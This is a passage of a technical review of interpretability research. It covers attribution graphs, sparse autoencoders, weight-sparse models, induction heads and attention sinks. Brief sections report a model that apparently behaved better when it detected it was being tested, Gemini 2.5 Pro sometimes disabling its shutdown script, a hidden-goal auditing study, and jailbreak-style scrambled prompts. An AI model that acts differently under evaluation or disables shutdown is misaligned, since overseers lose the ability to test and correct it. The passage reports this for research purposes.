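For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 that lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. In this path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

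The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised table, and there is a simple reason why the model needs such a step. If a feature reads both numbers directly, its total is some function of the first number plus some function of the second, $p(a) + q(b)$. But

$$\big[p(1)+q(4)\big] + \big[p(2)+q(3)\big] = \big[p(1)+q(3)\big] + \big[p(2)+q(4)\big]$$

A feature for sums equal to 5 should have a positive total for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same amount, because the same four numbers contribute to them. At least one of these totals must then be positive too, so the feature is active for a wrong sum. Haiku therefore can't recognise sums in general without an intermediate step.

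When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, so the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92. The experiments therefore support the claim that there are two separate paths better than they support a detailed account of either one.

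Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active in text that doesn't look like addition. In a list of academic references, for instance, it helps predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. When they asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools.

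Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so language models might use waves like those Nanda and colleagues found in their small transformer. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found periodic patterns in how language models represent numbers, and proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features broadly consistent with this, but some important ones, such as a feature for numbers that start with 95, are not waves. Apparently, the same computation can be split into features or into waves, and neither description captures all of it.

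A less expected result came from another of the studies, in which Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word at the line break made the next line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

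### What the features leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only the successful cases, and they say even these capture just a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures come from fixing the attention patterns. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows that the second "Sally" comes from the first. It doesn't show why the attention head attended to the first one, which is the interesting part. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose option B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was the right year.

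The remainder causes other failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This supports the worry that a compressed account will lose the exceptions. Someone trying to get around a model's safeguards is likely to write strange text, and that is where a dictionary trained on ordinary text works worst.

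The part of the activations that the features fail to capture also affects the model's average performance. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals. Its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much computation.

A replacement model may also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but they diverged quickly over the following layers. In one prompt about capitals, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps into one, which makes the graph easier to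 read but hides a mechanism the original may use.

It is also unclear whether the features are the model's own. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared. Ameisen and colleagues found that the features also depend on the size of the dictionary, becoming more specialised as it grows. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

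Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to decompose than a language model's activations, but the result shows that a good reconstruction does not prove the features are right.

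### Sparse features against linear probes

A more practical test is whether the features help with a task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that used tricks absent from the training examples. They compared a detector that used features from a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They had hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns and so work better on new tricks. The linear probe did better and needed much less compute. Partly for this reason, the team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

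The result held on other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. Sparse features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also doubts that reconstruction error is a good guide to usefulness, since newer designs had reduced it without a matching gain on the tasks.

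These comparisons favour the probe in one respect, because researchers can fit one only when they already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Nobody would have fitted a probe for "rabbit" at a line break unless they suspected that the model plans its rhymes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts this and recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering the unexpected, but not for studying something already identified. Other groups have continued to use attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

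### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a language model that needs less untangling. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

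They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This is a much clearer result than Li and Subramani got from whole heads and MLP layers in dense models.

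One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string ends, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides whether a Python list should end in one closing bracket or two. An attention head estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. This method is unreliable because the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted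 that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation predicted an error on inputs that nobody had used to find it, which is a good sign for the explanation.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the loss. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 small is bigger than that, and the largest models today are thousands of times bigger than GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues do not expect the most capable models to ever be trained this way.

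They hope instead to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers.

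Most of this evidence concerns circuits chosen for simple tasks, and Gao has said that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in a dense model with 70 million parameters. This suggests that the interpretable parts extend beyond the hand-picked circuits, but it doesn't reduce the compute that weight-sparse models need.

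### Full explanation or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what the field should aim for, given this record. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives his personal view that it should keep aiming for a full understanding of how networks work. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had given up that aim in favour of partial tools that solve specific problems.

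Gao compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from its output. He expects this to matter most when two explanations fit a model's outputs equally well, for example when the model may be hiding its intentions. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

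As evidence of progress, Gao cites a well-known circuit from 2022 that explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. The comparison favours the new method, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the older study explained an existing model, while the new one trained a model to be easy to explain.

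Google DeepMind argues from a different kind of example, Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in these tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it could detect that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to know how the model detected tests. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, but Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely.

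Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Google DeepMind wants researchers to measure progress by success on tasks like these, and says it wasted time in 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be. One critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind agrees that some people should do open-ended research but thinks too many already do.

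In the discussion of Gao's essay, one critic uses a version of the size argument to claim that full understanding is unattainable. The critic adds that looking up the details for one question at a time would not help, because the answer could still depend on structure elsewhere in the model. Gao has no precise definition of full understanding, but he proposes ways to measure progress towards it. One is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same. He says that the strictest measures so far give every existing method a score of zero. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve, but we would also expect scores of zero if full understanding were impossible.

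The case for Gao's policy would be much stronger if sparse models stayed readable as they grew and needed less extra compute. He thinks a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, is within reach. The case would be stronger still if researchers used the maps between sparse and dense models to find a serious fault in an existing model that probes and ordinary testing had missed. The bracket error doesn't meet that standard, since anyone who tried long lists would have found it.

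If the pragmatic policy is right, simpler methods will keep outperforming more laborious ones when researchers compare them fairly. Samuel Marks and colleagues showed one way to make this comparison when they trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. If prompts and probes keep finding such goals as well as circuits do, researchers have little reason to work out a full explanation. The policy would be harder to defend if models learned to hide what probes detect and only a detailed account of the mechanism revealed it.

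## Induction heads and the design of models that can recall

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "A B" appeared earlier and A has just appeared again, they raise the score of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found them in two-layer transformers without MLPs. The discovery was also useful outside interpretability, because other researchers turned this behaviour into a test for designs meant to replace attention.

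### How two heads complete a pattern

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a head must attend to the earlier "Sally" when the text reaches "Aunt" again. A head attends to earlier positions by comparing the current token with what each position contains, and at first the position of "Sally" contains no information about "Aunt". A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, copies the identity of each token into the next position. In a later layer, the induction head uses this copied information to attend to the token that followed "Aunt", and raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

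The rule works for any A and B, including tokens that never occurred together in the training data, so the heads are not looking up memorised word pairs. The induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head because it uses that head's output.

Theorists have since derived how such a pair forms in a simplified setting. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space. In experiments, only three of these accounted for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. As with modular addition, the theory came after other researchers had found the mechanism.

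### The evidence from 34 models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the measure rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models also began to make the mistakes one would expect from induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got worse at predicting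 "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the information it uses to match a position with the same information from the previous position, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, and eliminated almost all of it in those without MLPs.

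They had no ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and relied instead on correlations and a few striking examples, such as an induction head that also matched words across English, French and German. They acknowledged this difference and suggested another explanation for the correlations. Models may learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at once.

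### Copying is not the same as learning from examples

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean something else, a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to represent the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer.

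Few heads were both induction heads and function-vector heads, but heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore removed some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest of their 12 models, with 70 million parameters, both kinds mattered about equally.

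The choice of measure explained much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. In models with at least 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the difference in loss between early and late tokens more than function-vector heads did. Many function-vector heads also started as induction heads during training, so induction might still have been a necessary first stage.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context. These tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the training data. This model was far worse at repeating random sequences, had fewer and weaker induction heads, and never showed the sudden change in training. Ignoring the loss on the same number of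 randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers it could not copy from the prompt, it averaged 22.1 per cent, compared with 15.1 for the ordinary model. The main results come from one training run of each kind, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The experiment shows that the abrupt change isn't a necessary stage, but it leaves open whether few-shot learning needs induction heads, because some survived.

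Induction heads remain important for exact copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words and their meanings. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The original claim was therefore too broad, but induction heads contribute substantially to predicting repeated text, which is common.

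### A memory that doesn't grow

Attention makes copying easy because it keeps information about every earlier token. This is expensive. Each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory grows with the length itself. State space models avoid this by keeping a list of numbers $x_i$, called the state, and updating it for each new input $u_i$:

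$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i$$

The state stays the same size however long the text is. Such models did well on audio but were worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two small tests to look for the reason. In the induction test, a special token appears in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". They cited Olsson and colleagues' claim as the reason to expect these skills to matter.

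| | Induction test | Associative recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not reliably store the token that follows a particular event, or compare tokens at different places. They designed H3 to do both. One part of its state shifts by one place at each step, so the previous token is still available when the next one arrives. If the previous token was "a", a multiplication stores the current token, "2", in another part of the state for the rest of the text. When "a" comes up again, another multiplication retrieves the "2". The previous-token head and the induction head divide the work in much the same way.

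H3 also predicted real text better than Gated State Spaces did. Researchers usually measure this by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 reached 21.0, against 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer.

A version of H3 with two ordinary attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer's. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8. H3's perplexity was 3 points lower than that of Gated State Spaces when neither had attention, but only 0.2 lower when both did. The two attention layers apparently provided most of what H3 had been designed to provide.

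### Finding the missing skill in real text

By 2023, several designs without attention could pass the recall test and seemed to match transformers. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models and found that a gap with transformers remained. To locate it, they singled out the tokens that complete a pair already seen in the context, excluding pairs that were common in the training data, such as "of the". In a text that mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" is one of these tokens.

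Such tokens made up only 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average. The share varied from about 40 per cent, for a simple design without multiplications, to 100 per cent. In RWKV, a model with about 350 million parameters, the average loss on these tokens was about 0.66 higher than in a transformer. Spread over the whole text, that is

$$0.064 \times 0.66 \approx 0.042$$

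per token. The total gap was only about 0.036, because RWKV was slightly better on everything else. Size didn't make up for the weakness either. On the recall tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a model with 1.4 billion that used another design, Hyena.

The earlier tests didn't reveal this because each sequence had one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, so Arora and colleagues designed a test with several questions per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Attention models with a width of 64 passed it at every length they tried. Models without attention did well only when they were at least as wide as the sequence was long. These models combine tokens with filters, which are fixed weights for each distance, so a filter that fetches the token 10 places back can't fetch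 an answer 9 places back.

To test this diagnosis, they took a simple model built from such filters and added attention to three of its layers, sometimes only at selected tokens:

| Model, about 360 million parameters | Perplexity on recall tokens | Perplexity overall |
|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 5.98 | 11.01 |
| With attention at random tokens | 6.17 | 12.94 |
| With attention only at tokens that had occurred before | 2.35 | 9.54 |
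| With attention at every token | 1.95 | 8.59 |
| Transformer | 1.98 | 9.44 |

Attention at repeated tokens nearly closed the gap and attention at random tokens did not, which is good evidence that recall was the main problem. In the last two rows, the model with three full attention layers was much better than the transformer overall but scored almost the same on recall tokens. Recall therefore explains how such hybrids catch up with transformers, but their lead over transformers needs another explanation.

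### The price of exact recall

Could a better design recall everything with a small, fixed memory? Suppose a model reads 1,000 values, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and must then be able to return any of them. There are $50{,}000^{1000}$ possible lists. A memory of $B$ bits has only $2^B$ possible states. If there are more lists than states, two different lists must leave the memory in the same state, and the model will give a wrong answer for at least one of them. It therefore needs

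$$B \;\ge\; 1000 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

This is true of any architecture. Ordinary text takes fewer bits because it is partly predictable, but the number needed still grows as the text introduces more names and numbers. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for its test with several questions: the state of any recurrent model must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

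The limit of 15,600 bits, about two kilobytes, is far below what models actually use. A transformer with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 that stores each number in 16 bits keeps about 1.6 million bits for every token, roughly 100,000 times the 15.6 bits needed to identify the token. Models could therefore use much less memory without reaching the limit. When Arora and colleagues compared designs with equal amounts of memory, some recalled much more than others.

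Their own design, Based, combines two cheap forms of attention. Ordinary attention weights an earlier token by $e^{q\cdot k}$, where $q$ comes from the current token and $k$ from the earlier one. Linear attention replaces this with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, which lets the model add every token to one table of fixed size:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top$$

Here $v_i$ is the information to be retrieved. Engineers can enlarge the table by changing $\phi$, and so choose how much memory to use for recall. Linear attention alone is too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens exactly, so Based also uses ordinary attention over a window of about the last 64 tokens.

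| 1.3 billion parameters | Perplexity | Common-sense questions | Extracting facts from documents (FDA test) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 47.6% | 73.2% | 0.99 |
| Based | 7.43 | 46.7% | 24.4% | 24.3 |
| Mamba, a state space model | 7.48 | 46.8% | 12.9% | 25.7 |

Based extracted almost twice as many facts as Mamba at nearly the same speed, but only a third as many as the transformer. The three models scored almost equally on perplexity and the common-sense questions, so those measures alone would have hidden the difference. The models were trained on only 10 billion tokens, so we can infer little about commercial models from the exact scores.

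*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) turned small tests into a general method for screening new architectures. The method tests them on tasks such as recall and compression, then trains the promising ones at larger sizes. Across more than 500 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, performance on the small tasks correlated with perplexity. The correlation is enough to choose what to train next, even if nobody knows how the chosen model does the tasks.

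### Did the mechanism lead to the design?

The designers do credit interpretability. Fu and colleagues described their tests as a proposed "mechanistic basis for in-context learning", and *Zoology* lists mechanistic interpretability among its inspirations. But *Zoology* also traces associative recall to research on memory in 1969 and to Hopfield networks in 1982. Researchers were testing neural networks on versions of it by 2014, three years before the transformer, so engineers would have had the test without induction heads.

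Induction heads gave model designers a reason to think that recall mattered for language. That reason was partly wrong, since recall matters less for few-shot learning than Olsson and colleagues had proposed. The designs could still succeed because recall directly reduces the loss, as one would expect if nearly a third of tokens complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text.

The mechanism was also a poor guide to how hard the test should be. Models passed the version with one question but still fell short on real text. Arora and colleagues discovered this by sorting errors, without looking inside any network. But they sorted tokens by whether a pair had occurred before, which is almost the definition of induction. Someone who had never heard of induction heads could have sorted them the same way, but would have had many other ways to choose from.

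Engineers were adding attention layers to other designs before *Zoology* explained why this helped, so they would probably have arrived at hybrids from benchmarks alone. The mechanistic finding most likely shortened the search and suggested H3's structure, though that structure mattered much less once a model had some attention.

Developers of larger hybrids have given similar reasons for keeping attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses ordinary attention in a quarter of its layers, and its developers explained that linear attention is fast but weak at recall. Moonshot AI chose the same proportion for Kimi Linear a month later and tested it on recall with several questions, among other tasks. MiniMax, which had released large hybrid models, went back to full attention for its M2 model that October. It reported that hybrids had looked as good as full-attention models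 on standard benchmarks, but that larger hybrids were worse at multi-step reasoning. All these reasons concern measured performance and don't depend on knowing which heads do the copying.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses the mechanism more directly by building in a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. With 1.7 billion parameters, these models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did. The rest of the network formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

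### Does one case teach about others?

If universality held, a circuit found in one model would help us understand others. Induction heads are among the best evidence for it. Olsson and colleagues found them in every model they studied with more than one layer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small open models it examined. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a test of matching repeated patterns, while a random head would score about 0.01.

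Models vary more in how much they depend on induction heads. In the same study, removing the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three models but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models that had to predict artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but the one with 3 billion stayed somewhat above it. In models that reuse layers or add them during training, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that function-vector heads mattered more for tokens early in the text and induction heads for later ones.

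The mechanism can differ too. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some heads in GPT-2 use token positions. An earlier head finds the previous "Aunt" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Both mechanisms pass the same behavioural test, much as the Clock and Pizza algorithms both give correct sums.

A broader version of universality concerns whole representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture or learn from different kinds of data. For their main measure, they give two models the same inputs and check how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both. If six of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the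 other, the overlap is 0.6.

Two models can have the same nearest neighbour for every item even if the distances differ. Suppose one model places cat, dog and truck at 0, 1 and 9 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.5. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the truck is much further from the animals in the first.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that model size distorts many similarity scores. Unrelated representations can score higher just because they have more dimensions. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match scores higher by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Correcting for both effects largely removed the apparent convergence of overall geometry, but the agreement on near neighbours remained.

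The conclusion depends on what the measure compares as well as on scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of local and global similarity usually differ in both scale and what they compare. One alternative is to connect all the inputs by the shortest possible set of links and check whether two models produce the same links. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that larger models agree more on these links, which describe global structure, but that the trend is weaker when the lengths of the links must also match closely. As models grow, they therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are related, with a less clear increase in agreement on how far apart those inputs are.

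Such agreement would help someone carry a list of related concepts from one model to another. It is much weaker evidence that a circuit in one model will appear in the other, because two networks can group inputs in the same way and compute with them differently. In the case of induction, the need to recall earlier text carried over better than the circuit did. Any model of ordinary text benefits from recalling what came earlier, and H3 and Based recall it without a transformer's induction heads.

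## Attention sinks and changes to the attention layer

In many language models, most attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Often it is only a marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that in a typical prompt, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model gives this marker almost 80 per cent of its attention. Researchers had noticed the pattern by 2019 and called it "null attention" or a "no-op", but it is now usually called an attention sink.

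Induction heads influenced the search for alternatives to attention. Attention sinks led engineers to change the attention layer itself, even though nobody could explain the rest of the model.

### Weights that must add up to one

An attention head gives each available token $j$ a score $s_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Attention weights are always positive and add up to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. If four irrelevant tokens each score 0, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head adds a useless average of the four to the residual stream.

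If we now add a fifth token that scores 4, the other four get only $1/58.6$, or about 0.017 each, since $e^4$ is about 54.6, and the fifth gets 0.93. If the vector that the head copies from the fifth token is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The head can still react to a real match, because if one of the four tokens scored 8, it would get 98 per cent of the weight.

The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The head copies a smaller vector from the start marker than from any other token.

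Sinks usually come with massive activations, which *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes as a handful of values in the residual stream, 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. They occur in the same few dimensions whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how they produce sinks. A few early MLP layers write the huge values, and the residual stream carries them forward. Each attention layer first rescales its input to a standard size, and the huge values dominate the result. The first token therefore looks nearly the same in every text, and heads can learn to match it.

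This account has some experimental support. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a single number in the first token's representation removed the massive activations in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The first token's share of attention in the next block fell from about 89 to 46 per cent, which is still a lot. Models also differ. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that setting a constant in the heads' queries to zero is enough to weaken the sink drastically in that model.

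### Keeping the first four tokens

An obvious way to limit the memory that attention needs is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed that this fails as soon as the first tokens drop out, and that keeping four of them fixes it. They tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
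|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The softmax example shows why removing the sink does so much damage. The weight on each irrelevant token rises about 15-fold, from 0.017 back to 0.25, in every head that relied on the sink. Replacing the original words with line breaks worked nearly as well, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their content. Some models depend on them less, such as Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without them.

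With this change, several existing models could process 4 million tokens without retraining, up to 22 times faster than if they recomputed the window for each new token. But they couldn't use anything that had dropped out of the window. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) still describes keeping the first four tokens as the remedy for models with sliding windows.

Xiao and colleagues also trained three 160-million-parameter models to test whether a purpose-built sink would work better. For one model, they began every training text with the same extra token, which had a learned embedding. This model gave stable results when it kept only that token, while an ordinary model needed to keep at least two.

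Another model used Evan Miller's proposal to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax. This is equivalent to adding an invisible, empty token that scores 0. In the example above, it would only reduce each of the four weights from 0.25 to 0.2, unless the model also learned to give irrelevant tokens negative scores. The trained model still relied on the first tokens of the text, and without them its perplexity was 29,214.

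### Blank tokens for images

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found something similar in transformers that process images. These models cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some patches in plain areas of background had unusually large activations, which showed up as spots in the attention maps. They concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches for internal computations. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) lists the claims behind this explanation: the outliers are the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest activations, they appear in models with more than 300 million parameters, and they hold little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image.

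They added extra tokens with no image content, called registers, and retrained the models. They report that this removed the outliers entirely, made the attention maps smoother and set a new record among self-supervised models on tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image. A later study, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), found the neurons that create the outliers and edited their activations to imitate registers. This method takes more knowledge of the mechanism but requires no retraining.

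An extra token can serve as a register, which gives a network somewhere to store information, or as an attention sink, which is useful in a language model because it contains almost no information.

### A learned sink term

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a small change to their softmax, which it compares to Miller's proposal and to attention sinks. Each head learns a number $b$ that appears only in the denominator:

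$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

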